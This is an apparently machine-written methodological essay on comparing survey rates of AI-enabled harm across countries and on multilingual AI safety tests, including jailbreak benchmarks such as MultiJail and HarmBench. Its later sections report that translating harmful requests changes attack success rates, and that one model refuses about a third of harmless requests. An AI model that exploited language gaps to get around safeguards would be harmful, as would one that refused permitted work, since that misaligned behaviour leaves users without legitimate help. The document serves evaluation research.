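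*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) takes a middle position. It treats countries' scores on social liberalism only as a ranking, not as measurements, even at the top and bottom of the list. It also uses a check that doesn't depend on an invariance test. Most of its countries appear in more than one survey programme, so the researchers could compare the programmes' results, and these disagreed. The same check would suit harm surveys, where it exposed the implausible fall in Bulgaria's rate of partner violence.

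### *The Mismeasure of Culture*

Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) go further than most critics in *The Mismeasure of Culture* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*), whose subtitle calls measurement invariance "rarely appropriate" for comparative research in psychology. They describe a tension between proponents of invariance and practitioners frustrated by its stringent standards. According to a reply by Sterner and Goretzko (2026), *The mismeasure of comparability*, Kusano and colleagues argue that strict requirements can obscure theoretically meaningful differences between countries.

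Suppose women in one country are more likely than women elsewhere to describe sex they could not refuse as rape. An invariance test may flag a survey question that asks whether they were raped. A researcher studying how women understand consent should keep the question, because she wants to study that difference. For a researcher measuring how often such acts happen, the same difference is a bias. With data like this, researchers need to say what they want to measure before they can decide whether a flagged question is a problem.

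Sterner and Goretzko agree that invariance should not be a precondition for comparing countries, but doubt that correlating countries' scores with external indices can separate real differences from bias. They simulated data resembling those of Kusano, Napier and Jost, with item baselines or thresholds that differed between countries. These differences generally weakened the correlations and made them unstable. They inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction. Adjusting countries' total scores for demographic differences did not solve the problem, because the bias was in individual items.

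Differences in disclosure could easily hide real differences in harm between countries. If the true rates of a harm in three countries are 3, 4 and 6 per cent, and 80, 60 and 40 per cent of those affected disclose it, a survey will report 2.4 per cent in all three. Even complete and accurate hospital records would then not correlate with the survey's rates, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the records were at fault.

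In *Don't let MI be misunderstood*, Sterner, Pargent and Goretzko (2026) propose asking what caused the non-invariance instead of treating invariance as a pass or a fail. They use diagrams with arrows from causes to effects so that researchers can include likely causes in their models. If the cause is the survey mode, researchers can compare countries that used the same mode, or randomly assign modes within each country and estimate the effect. Shame is harder to handle because surveys seldom measure it.

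Such a diagram would also have shown the researcher a problem with checking her survey against police records. Trust in the authorities probably affects both whether victims talk to interviewers and whether they go to the police. She needs a record that doesn't depend on victims speaking up, such as the server logs of a nudification app. If investigators seized them, the logs could show how many pictures the app's users in each country had made, but they would miss other apps and would not show who was hurt.

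## What international surveys of AI-enabled harm can support

Researchers rarely have server logs or other outside records of AI-enabled harm, so readers have to judge whether two countries' rates are comparable from the questions, the samples and the way people answered. Two projects have asked about sexual deepfakes in many countries. One surveyed adults online in ten countries. The other ran household surveys of children in 21 countries but has published rates for AI-made images in only nine.

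### Deepfake videos of adults in ten countries

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed 16,693 adults in May and June 2023. Umbach works at Google and Henry at RMIT University, and their paper names no funder. The pollster YouGov recruited at least 1,600 people per country from its online panels, with quotas for age, gender and region, and the researchers weighted the answers to match each population. YouGov translated the survey into Danish, Dutch, French, Polish, Spanish and Korean, and native speakers working with the team checked and edited the translations. Everyone answered online, so differences in survey mode can't explain the gaps between countries, as they might in the EU's survey of violence against women.

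The survey's best-known result is that 2.2 per cent of adults had been victims of deepfake pornography since the age of 18. To be counted, people had to report that somebody had digitally altered a sexual image of them, that the image was a video, and that the video was a deepfake. Anyone who answered "don't know" was left out. The figure also excludes still images, such as a holiday photo that a colleague has put through a nudification app. Umbach and colleagues accept that the figure may be too low, partly because some victims may not have known that the video was a deepfake.

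The same survey shows how much these filters matter. In Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, 8.0 per cent of respondents said that someone had created a digitally altered nude or sexual image of them without permission, but only 1.2 per cent said that someone had created a deepfake video of them. The larger figure includes pictures edited by hand, and the smaller one leaves out AI-made stills. If nobody gave a false answer, the share of adults who knew of an AI-altered nude or sexual image of themselves lies between the two.

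The 2025 paper also gives rates for image-based abuse in general, meaning that somebody had photographed or filmed the respondent in a sexual way without permission, or had altered, stolen, shared or threatened to share an image.

| Country | Victim of a deepfake video (95% interval) | Made, shared or threatened to share one | Knew at least a little about such videos | Victim of any image-based abuse |
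|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.7% (2.8–4.7) | 2.4% | 33% | 24.5% |
| South Korea | 3.1% (2.3–4.0) | 1.2% | 30% | 18.8% |
| Mexico | 2.9% (2.2–3.8) | 1.2% | 26% | 29.8% |
| United States | 2.3% (1.6–3.1) | 2.6% | 31% | 24.2% |
| France | 1.6% (1.1–2.3) | 1.1% | 23% | 16.7% |
| Spain | 1.4% (0.9–2.1) | 0.8% | 23% | 18.7% |
| Denmark | 1.0% (0.6–1.6) | 0.7% | 21% | 17.6% |
| Netherlands | 1.0% (0.6–1.6) | 0.4% | 39% | 15.0% |
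| Poland | 0.9% (0.5–1.4) | 0.5% | 19% | 13.6% |
| Belgium | 0.7% (0.4–1.2) | 0.3% | 32% | 15.9% |

Familiarity with the word "deepfake" looks like a weak explanation for why people report deepfakes more often in some countries than in others. The Dutch knew most about deepfakes but had one of the lowest rates, and across the ten countries the correlation between familiarity and victimisation is only about 0.23. Translation is also unlikely to explain all of the gaps, since Mexicans and Spaniards both answered in Spanish, yet the Mexican rate was twice as high.

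False answers are harder to dismiss. Countries where more people said they were victims of deepfake abuse also tended to have more people who said they were perpetrators, with a correlation of about 0.77. The abuse may be more common in those countries, but it could also be that more panel members there ticked yes without reading, which would raise both rates. When rates are this low, a small share of false yes answers can make up much of the total.

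Surprisingly, men were also about twice as likely as women to say that someone had made a deepfake video of them (1.6 against 0.7 per cent). Research on deepfake videos online suggests that about 96 per cent are sexualised images of women actors and musicians. Umbach and colleagues point out that celebrities seldom answer surveys, and that criminals who blackmail men with fake videos may never publish them. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't ask why anyone had made the videos, so the survey can't confirm the one about blackmail.

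We can be fairly confident that the rate is higher in Australia than in Belgium. Even if we take the bottom of Australia's interval and the top of Belgium's, the Australian rate is 2.3 times as high, so the gap would not close if Australian victims were twice as likely to disclose. Fewer of those who qualified finished the survey in Belgium (71 per cent) than in Australia (89 per cent), but this would account for the gap only if about 11 per cent of the Belgians who left were victims, compared with 0.7 per cent of those who finished. We can infer very little from the order of the six countries with the lowest rates, because their intervals overlap so much.

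The South Korean results need more caution. In that sample, 15 per cent of respondents described themselves as bisexual, compared with 3 to 7 per cent elsewhere, and the researchers suspect that more conservative people declined to take part. Across the ten countries, 38.5 per cent of LGBTQ+ respondents reported image-based abuse, compared with 20.5 per cent of other respondents. If the LGBTQ+ share of the Korean sample is ten percentage points too high and the gap in abuse rates is similar there, this alone would raise the Korean rate by about 1.8 percentage points.

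Age differences between countries also affect comparisons, because each country's results are weighted to its own population. About a third of respondents under 35 reported image-based abuse, roughly twice the rate among older people, even though older people had had more years in which to experience it. If the rate for each age group were the same in every country, a country where 40 per cent of adults are under 35 would have an overall rate about 2.6 points higher than one where 25 per cent are. That could account for a small part of the 16-point gap between Mexico and Poland.

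The ten-country averages, 2.2 and 22.6 per cent, are weighted by population, so they mostly reflect the United States and Mexico. Six of the ten countries are below the first average and seven are below the second, so neither is a good estimate for a typical country.

### Has deepfake abuse become more common?

In the 2023 survey, 1.8 per cent had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake video, while 6.2 per cent had watched one of a celebrity and 2.9 per cent had watched one of an ordinary person. Döring and Le (2026) report that in a later study by Umbach and other colleagues, 3.2 per cent of adults in three countries had created, distributed or threatened to distribute AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, and 18.0 per cent had viewed such images.

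The threefold difference in reported viewing between the two surveys could reflect how they were designed rather than a change in viewing. One survey covered ten countries and the other three, and national rates of perpetration in 2023 ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 per cent, so the choice of countries alone could produce a large change. The 2023 survey also put its question about viewing only to respondents who knew at least a little about deepfake pornography. The published percentages count the other 72 per cent as never having seen any. A later survey that put the question to everyone would find more viewers even if habits had not changed.

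Xinhua reported in 2026 that 7 per cent of adults in Australia, Britain and the United States had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse. This is far above the Australian and American rates from 2023, but those covered only videos, so the figures are not directly comparable. Abuse has probably grown as AI image tools have spread. To measure the growth, researchers would need to repeat the 2023 questions with new samples in the ten countries surveyed then.

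### AI-made sexual images of children

Disrupting Harm is a study of sexual abuse of children that involves digital technology. UNICEF runs it with the police organisation INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. Safe Online, a fund for protecting children on the internet, has funded it with US$15 million over two rounds. In each country, the project surveys about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and a parent or guardian of each. In the second round, UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos drew samples designed to cover between 91 and 100 per cent of each country.

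The survey reported in UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) asked children how often they had experienced each of several forms of abuse in the past year. The second round added the item "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". The answers ranged from "never" to "very often", and UNICEF counted every answer except "never" as a yes.

This item describes an act instead of using a word such as "deepfake", which some children wouldn't know. Unlike the adult survey, it covers still pictures as well as videos, and it refers to one year. But it requires a child to know which tool somebody used. A young woman from Montenegro told the project's interviewers that someone had put her head on another person's body and sent her the picture through a fake Instagram profile. An app could have done that, but so could a classmate with an image editor, so it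 isn't obvious how she should answer.

| Country | AI-made sexual images of the child | Estimated number of children | Sexual images shared without permission | Any of seven forms of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,277 | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,364 | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 501,666 | 2.8% | 18.5% |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 95,968 | 1.7% | 20.1% |
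| Mexico | 1.4% | 179,625 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,468 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,195 | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,254 | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| Montenegro | 0.4% | 195 | 0.7% | 10.3% |

With about 1,000 children surveyed per country, Montenegro's rate represents about four children and Pakistan's about 12. Treating the Pakistani sample as a simple random one, which overstates its precision, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.6 to 2.1 per cent. The estimate of 280,468 children could then be anywhere from about 150,000 to 500,000. The survey also cannot show whether the harm is more common in Armenia, Serbia or Montenegro, and a few children misreading the question could account for any of those three rates.

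The larger gaps are not due to chance. About 43 children in North Macedonia said yes to the question about AI-made images, roughly ten times as many as in Montenegro, although the two countries have nearly the same rate for the seven forms of abuse combined. Children in Montenegro reported unwanted sexual images and requests about as often as those in North Macedonia, so they were not reluctant to report abuse in general. They might still have been more reluctant to report the gravest acts. In North Macedonia the rates for AI-made images, threats to share images, and blackmail to force sexual activity are nearly equal, at 4.3, 4.2 and 4.4 per cent. The same children may have suffered all three, as often happens in sexual extortion, or some children may have given the same answer to every item. UNICEF could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how many children said yes to all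 of the items, and how many of those also gave inconsistent answers elsewhere.

In Pakistan, children reported AI-made images about ten times as often as the sharing of sexual images without permission, while in most other countries the two rates are similar. The difference could be real, because where girls seldom send nude pictures of themselves, someone who wants to harm a girl may have to fabricate one. But children may also find it easier to tell a stranger about a fake picture than a real one, because a real one suggests that they posed for it. And some Pakistani children may count a faked embrace as a sexual image. The survey can't separate these explanations, and because the ratio compares about 12 children with one, chance also affects its size.

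Translation is less likely to explain the gap between the Dominican Republic and Mexico, because the interviews in both countries were presumably in Spanish. The Dominican rate is about three times the Mexican rate, and sampling error can't account for all of the difference. So either the harm is more common among Dominican children, or they are more likely to find out about it or report it.

### What UNICEF says about comparing countries

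UNICEF describes the seven questions shared by both rounds of *Disrupting Harm* as a "comparable" measure, but says that readers should not use its main table to rank or compare countries. Rates in that table run from 4.3 per cent in Armenia to 42.5 per cent in the Philippines. According to UNICEF, a high rate may mean that children recognise abuse more readily and feel more comfortable talking about it. The list of acts may also miss forms of abuse common in some countries. UNICEF's two statements are consistent if "comparable" refers only to the questions, not the answers. However, Safe Online, which funds the project, writes on its project page that the first round "allows comparisons between countries to spot common trends".

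That claim is reasonable for patterns that appear within each country. For example, UNICEF sorted reported cases of abuse by whether the child knew the perpetrator, and in all 21 countries, perpetrators the child knew outnumbered strangers. Many children did not identify the perpetrator or preferred not to say, and in Malaysia and Viet Nam these were more than half of cases. But even if every unidentified perpetrator was a stranger, those known to the child would still be the majority in 16 of the 21 countries. Differences between countries in overall disclosure don't affect this result. If children are more willing to report strangers than relatives, the true share of known perpetrators would be even higher.

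The survey supports weaker conclusions about levels. In the same round, Tanzania's rate was 9.0 per cent and neighbouring Uganda's was 38.5 per cent. Differences in disclosure alone could explain this fourfold gap only if Tanzanian children were at most a quarter as likely as Ugandan children to report what happened to them. That is possible, but the gap is large enough to justify studying what differs between the two countries, though it doesn't justify telling the Tanzanian government that its children are safe.

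Researchers cannot yet measure a trend in AI-made images because UNICEF's first survey round had no question about them. They could measure one after a third round if UNICEF repeated the second-round question in the same countries.

### Why UNICEF's totals differ

In February 2026 UNICEF wrote that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had "disclosed" sexual deepfake abuse, but the project had interviewed only about 11,000 children there. The researchers projected the total by multiplying each national rate by the UN's 2024 population figures and an estimate of how many children use the internet. An error in the estimate of internet use would change the total even if every child had answered correctly.

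The September report gives 1.1 million for nine countries. The February statement did not name its 11 countries, but INTERPOL's *Disrupting Harm* page lists the 12 in the second round. Three of them, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia, are missing from the September table, so the February total must have included at least two of those three. UNICEF says it used the nine countries with data available when the report came out, but that doesn't explain why an estimate from seven months earlier could cover 11.

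The September report also contains a figure of 1.2 million, which is easy to confuse with the February figure but measures a different harm. It is the number of children in the nine countries who had been threatened with the distribution of sexual images, real or fake.

Brazil and Pakistan account for 70 per cent of the estimated 1.1 million victims because they have many more children than the other seven countries. Pakistan's rate is well below North Macedonia's, but its estimated total is more than 50 times as large. A government deciding where to send support workers may care about the total, but a parent who wants to know how likely the harm is needs the rate.

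The report's best-known figure, 20 million children or "about 1 in 5", counts only the seven forms of abuse that both rounds asked about, which do not include AI-made images. The 20 million and the "1 in 5" also don't match. UNICEF's 18 per cent is an unweighted average of 21 national rates, so Montenegro counts as much as Indonesia. Dividing each country's estimated number of victims by its rate and adding the results gives about 128 million internet-using children. Twenty million is about 16 per cent of them, or closer to one in six.

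National reports from the same project can give slightly different rates from the 21-country table. For Montenegro, Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm in Montenegro media FAQ* (2026), which lists fake AI-generated images among the forms surveyed, gives 11 per cent, against 10.3 per cent in the table. For North Macedonia, UNICEF's *1 in 10 children in North Macedonia subjected to technology-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) gives 10 per cent, against 9.4 per cent. UNICEF told editors that it had harmonised and adjusted some indicators so that countries could be compared, so anyone comparing two countries should take both figures from the same table.

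### Who is missing

Umbach and colleagues rightly left out countries where answering detailed questions about sexual images might endanger respondents, or where they could not direct victims to local help. The survey therefore omits places where such images may do the most damage. Seven of the ten countries are in Europe or North America, not counting Mexico, and the researchers note that the list leans towards rich Western democracies. The results cannot support a claim about a global rate, and the gap between the lowest and highest national rates might be wider if the survey had covered the excluded countries.

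The project on children included countries that the adult survey left out, such as Pakistan and Ethiopia. Safe Online lists 25 countries across the project's two rounds, but four of them, South Africa, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia, are not among the 21 in the September report.

Neither project covers people who are offline. The adult project used online panels, whose members also signed up to answer surveys and may spend more time on the internet than their neighbours. Umbach and colleagues told panel members the subject at the start and let them leave, which is good practice but may have put off some victims. The children's project deliberately surveyed only internet users, which excludes far more children in some countries than in others. Ethiopia has nearly half as many people as Indonesia, but UNICEF's figures imply that it has only about a seventh as many internet-using children aged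 12 to 17. Most Ethiopian children are therefore outside the survey.

Surveying only children who use the internet hardly matters for unwanted messages, since a child who never goes online can't receive them. But someone can photograph a girl at school and use AI to make a fake nude picture of her even if she never goes online. A girl who is offline may also be less likely to find out. The rate among all children could therefore be higher than the rate among internet users, and multiplying the latter by the number of internet users leaves out some victims.

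Interviews can reach people whom a survey doesn't. In Serbia, ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF (2026) supplemented the household survey with an analysis of national law and interviews with police, front-line workers and young people who had been abused as children. These interviews can reveal forms of abuse that the questionnaire missed. They can't be used to estimate how common the abuse is, because the researchers chose people who had suffered it or dealt with it.

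### Checking the surveys without an invariance test

Neither paper by Umbach and colleagues reports an invariance test. UNICEF bases its case for comparability on asking children the same seven questions in both rounds. The AI items offer little to test because each project uses only one item or one chain of filter questions. Researchers could test UNICEF's seven forms of abuse for invariance, but these are different acts, often committed by different people, rather than a scale like the European one for psychological violence by a partner.

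Comparing different surveys of the same country is a more useful check. Umbach and colleagues compared their results on the sharing of intimate images without consent with those of earlier national surveys. They found a rate of 14.0 per cent in the United States, compared with 8.0 per cent in an earlier survey, and 15.9 per cent in Australia, compared with 11.0 per cent found by the online safety regulator. They suggest that the harm may have grown, partly because people spent more time online during the pandemic, but warn that the surveys used different definitions and methods.

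Whatever the cause, these differences are as large as many of the gaps between countries, and they can reverse a comparison. In the newer survey, Australia has a slightly higher rate than the United States. But comparing the regulator's figure for Australia with the newer survey's figure for the United States would suggest that Americans suffer this abuse more often. A comparison between countries should therefore use one survey with one questionnaire, even when a better national survey exists for one of the countries.

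Mexico is the only country in both the adult survey and the project on children. The rates for AI-made imagery in Mexico are 2.9 per cent of adults and 1.4 per cent of children. These rates do not show whether adults are at greater risk, because the adults reported on videos over the whole period since they turned 18, while the children reported on images of any kind over a single year.

### What a survey of AI-enabled fraud would need

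Voice-clone fraud and other AI-enabled scams are harder to compare across countries. The Global Anti Scam Alliance's survey of 42 markets covers scams of every kind, so it can support rough comparisons of how many people lost money to scams, but not of how many lost money to scams that used AI.

The filters in the adult survey of deepfakes suggest a better design for a fraud survey. Interviewers would first ask everyone whether, in the past 12 months, they had sent money to a caller who pretended to be a relative or friend. They would then ask those who said yes whether the voice sounded like that person, and then whether they had any evidence that it was cloned. "Don't know" should be one of the answers, and researchers should publish how many people chose it. The headline rate in the deepfake survey left out people who gave that answer.

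As with fake images, the first question would give a rate that countries could compare, but the last would give only a range for the share that involved AI. If 2 per cent of people in a country had paid such a caller, and a quarter of them had evidence of a clone while half didn't know whether the voice was cloned, the rate of voice-clone fraud would be between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. A second country with a range of 0.2 to 0.4 per cent would almost certainly have less voice-clone fraud, unless its victims were much less willing to admit that they had paid. If the second country's range were 0.4 to 1.2 per cent, the survey could not show which country had more.

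## Safety tests of AI models after translation

Researchers who test an AI model don't depend on victims to recognise and report a harm, because they choose the requests and see every answer. They can also test the same model in every language, whereas a survey has to question different people in each country. Languages should therefore be easier to compare than countries, but the requests have to be translated, and a model may answer translated requests differently for reasons that have little to do with how safe it is.

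### The usual test

In most multilingual safety tests, researchers translate a fixed set of harmful requests from English and compare the share of unsafe answers in each language. One popular set, MultiJail, has 315 requests in ten languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual scoring, in which a language model sorts the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, and researchers report the attack success rate.

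Many researchers expect models to be less safe in languages with little text online (low-resource languages). Mustafa and Wu explain that models learn many languages from the text used in the first stage of training, but later safety training covers fewer of them. They cite a test in which a safety score was 56 per cent in Chinese and 46 per cent in Swahili.

Recent tests differ on whether models are less safe after translation. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 75 requests from HarmBench, a standard English set. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9 per cent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages and found that a larger Llama model was safer after translation.

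| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

The two columns of unsafe answers differ in wording as well as language. The first column uses the original English requests. For the second, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful words in each request with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with new words. Wording can change the rate of unsafe answers even within one language. Paraphrasing requests from another set raised the rate for all seven models they compared, by up to 3.7 percentage points.

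A model that refused every request would get a perfect score in every language on the usual safety test, so the last column shows how often each model refused harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B has a very low unsafe rate, but it also refused about a third of these requests. Human raters judged only 65 per cent of the requests labelled harmless to be harmless, so its true refusal rate for harmless requests may be lower.

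Other tests find smaller gaps. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) gave 14 models 2,680 prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese and scored the answers from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). For 11 of the models, the average over all four languages was within 0.04 of the English score. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages. That average includes English, so the other three languages must have averaged about 0.49, or 0.16 below English.

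GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 in all four languages because the companies' moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the models. The filters therefore worked equally well in all four languages, but the scores don't measure how the models themselves would respond.

### What two rates must have in common

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an unsafe rate to a survival rate in a drug trial. Both are estimates, and comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate the same quantity. It would be misleading to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Safety researchers do something similar when they compare a rate based on one answer per prompt with a rate that counts a prompt as a failure if any of many answers is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 prompts to one model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers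 more random, and got at least one unsafe answer to 83 per cent of them. An earlier study of the same model and prompts, with a different judge, counted one answer each and reported 31 per cent.

The rule for counting unsafe answers can create a gap between languages even when researchers apply it consistently. Suppose that in English a model always answers 10 of 100 prompts unsafely and never the other 90, while in Swahili it has a 10 per cent chance of answering each prompt unsafely. If researchers send each prompt once, they should find a rate of about 10 per cent in both languages. If they send each prompt ten times and count it as unsafe when any answer is unsafe, the English rate is still 10 per cent, but the Swahili rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The study described in the next part found that models give less consistent answers in low-resource languages. The single-answer rate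 matters more if the concern is people who ask once, and the ten-answer rate if it is people who keep trying.

To be comparable, two rates that estimate the same quantity must also measure it accurately, which requires prompts that are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from an earlier study against the company policy they were meant to violate. Only one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

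The test must also measure safety and not ability. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of an intelligence test in a language that some of the children don't speak. Gaikwad found the same problem in HarmBench, a safety test that includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The model Gaikwad tested supplied song lyrics in English but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba. This made it look safer in Yoruba, so Gaikwad left these requests out of the results.

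Finally, the judge has to make each kind of mistake equally often on both sides of the comparison. The arithmetic is the same as for surveys, except that the share of unsafe answers the judge catches replaces the disclosure rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give unsafe answers half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system.

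### Splitting the rate into its parts

A gap between languages can therefore come from the model, the language, the prompts, the translation or the judge. Gaikwad accepts that a small experiment can't tell these apart. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate several of them with item response theory, treating the AI models as the people taking the test and the prompts as its items. In their equation, the chance of a safe answer is

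P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much that safety changes in the language of the prompt. β is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the further difficulty it adds to this prompt. The discrimination α is how sharply the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. A prompt with a τ far from zero has differential item functioning.

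For example, suppose a model has a θ of 1 and a prompt has a β of 0 and an α of 2. Suppose also that in Swahili the language adds 0.2 to the difficulty, the model's safety is 0.1 lower, and this particular prompt is 0.5 harder than its English version.

| Language and terms included | Safety minus difficulty | Chance of an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 12% |
| Swahili, with γ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 17% |
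| Swahili, with δ = −0.1 as well | 0.7 | 20% |
| Swahili, with τ = 0.5 as well | 0.2 | 40% |

The usual test would show only that the unsafe rate rose from 12 to 40 per cent. The equation attributes 20 of those 28 percentage points to the prompt. If a bad translation caused those 20 points, a better one would remove them without any change to the model.

However, the equation can't fully separate the effects of the models, the language and the translation. Adding 0.3 to γ and to every model's δ in Swahili leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If all the models are less safe in Swahili, we therefore can't tell from the answers whether that is because of the models or the language, and the split depends on the analyst's assumptions. The same is true of γ and τ, so if every Swahili translation were off by the same amount, the error would look like a property of the language.

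To separate γ from τ, Zhang and colleagues needed anchor prompts. They first discarded prompts that models answered safely less than 5 per cent or more than 95 per cent of the time, because these provide little information. For each remaining prompt, they calculated a statistic that measures how differently it behaves in English and in each other language, averaged it over the languages, and chose the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors. The statistical model keeps the anchors' τ close to zero and pulls the τ of most other prompts towards zero unless there is strong evidence against this.

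The standard procedures for choosing anchors had failed. One of them, which removes suspicious prompts in rounds, left none, because hardly any behave identically in ten languages. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested their own method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts were biased. When half the prompts were biased, equally often in each direction, only 4 per cent of the chosen anchors were biased. When all the biased prompts were biased in the same direction, the figure was 60 per cent, which is worse than choosing at random. With the mixture of directions estimated from their real data, it was 27 per cent. So the method works well if translation makes some prompts harder and others easier, but not if it shifts most of them in the same direction.

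### Models that were less safe in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four settings that control how random the answers are, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, about 1.9 million of them.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22 per cent of the English prompts and 12 per cent of the Bengali ones. Different settings of one model behave very similarly, so the 22 configurations are not independent pieces of evidence. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one configuration of each model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English.

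A model may look safe in Javanese because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to check Grok's answers for signs of this, and it found them in 2.2 per cent. Excluding these answers raised the unsafe rate from 15.4 to 16.1 per cent in Javanese and from 22.0 to 22.3 per cent in English, so the gap remained. But the check assumed that Grok understood every request it refused, so it would have missed any refusal triggered by one alarming word in a request Grok otherwise didn't understand.

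Another explanation is that prompts written in English work better in English. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, because all the models received the same prompts and only some were least safe in English. They also repeated the analysis on another set of prompts, XSafety, and found that 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. These included eight GPT configurations that had not been least safe in English on MultiJail, and eight fewer Grok configurations than on MultiJail. The pattern therefore also appears outside MultiJail, but a model's least safe language partly depends on which prompts researchers use. Zhang and colleagues say they do not know what causes the pattern.

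### Mistranslated prompts and foreign ideas

Zhang and colleagues estimated translation quality with four automatic measures and compared it with each prompt's τ. Better-translated prompts had slightly lower τ, but the correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality explained about 1 per cent of the variation.

This figure can mislead because it describes the average prompt, and most of the translations were adequate. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed. Together these made up about 11 per cent of the translations, although native speakers were supposed to have checked the set already. The average τ was 0.58 for the poor translations and 0.13 for the good ones. A few bad translations can greatly distort the results for individual prompts and still explain little of the overall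 variation. The automatic measures are also crude. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali and only 0.09 in Chinese.

Among the prompts with the most extreme τ, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, four in Bengali and two in Chinese. In Bengali, a slang term for starting a car without its key became "warm a car", and illegal drugs became medicine. A slang verb for drugging somebody's drink lost that meaning in both languages, so the prompt asked only about drinking it. τ was positive in all six cases, meaning the models gave more unsafe answers than the English results would predict. Most of these translations had weakened or removed the harmful meaning, so some of the answers counted as unsafe may have been reasonable replies to a milder question.

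Mistranslation only partly explains the most extreme prompt, the one about the car. It also had a τ of more than 5 in Swahili, Thai, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian, and the Thai version is not among the six severe mistranslations. Since the prompt looks odd in so many languages, the English version may be the odd one. Models may refuse the English slang term unusually reliably because it appears in many texts about crime, while its plain equivalents in other languages don't. The equation can't show whether the English version is odd, because it fixes τ at zero in English.

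Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of English as the reference language mattered by refitting the equation with each of the other nine languages in its place. On average, two lists of the 100 prompts with the highest τ had roughly 55 prompts in common, far more than chance would produce. The finding about English hardly changed, and 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English. So the method can identify many of the troublesome prompts, but the exact value of any prompt's τ depends too much on the reference language to be relied on.

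To look for causes other than translation, native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translation ratings and extreme τ, and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch. Some mentioned things that mean little outside the United States, such as Social Security numbers or the FBI. In five of the 12, the request also seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual in the other language. Because the sample is so small, Zhang and colleagues call cultural mismatch a plausible but unconfirmed contributor. They report no similar check on prompts with an ordinary τ. If native speakers found a mismatch in 40 per cent of those prompts too, cultural mismatch would not explain the extreme values.

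Some prompts were doubtful tests of safety in every language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using your credit card. These ratings were not related to τ, so such prompts probably don't explain the gaps between languages. But they affect the unsafe rate, because a model that refuses a sensible question about credit cards still counts as safe.

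Zhang and colleagues list several other limits. Language models used as judges may be biased between languages, despite the checks against human graders. The anchors are only relatively stable across languages. The study covered only models whose weights are not public.

### Do prompts separate models equally well in every language?

The equation also restricts each prompt to the same discrimination α in all ten languages, but lets the gap τ differ between them. In the terms of invariance testing, Zhang and colleagues assumed metric invariance but let scalar invariance fail for individual prompts.

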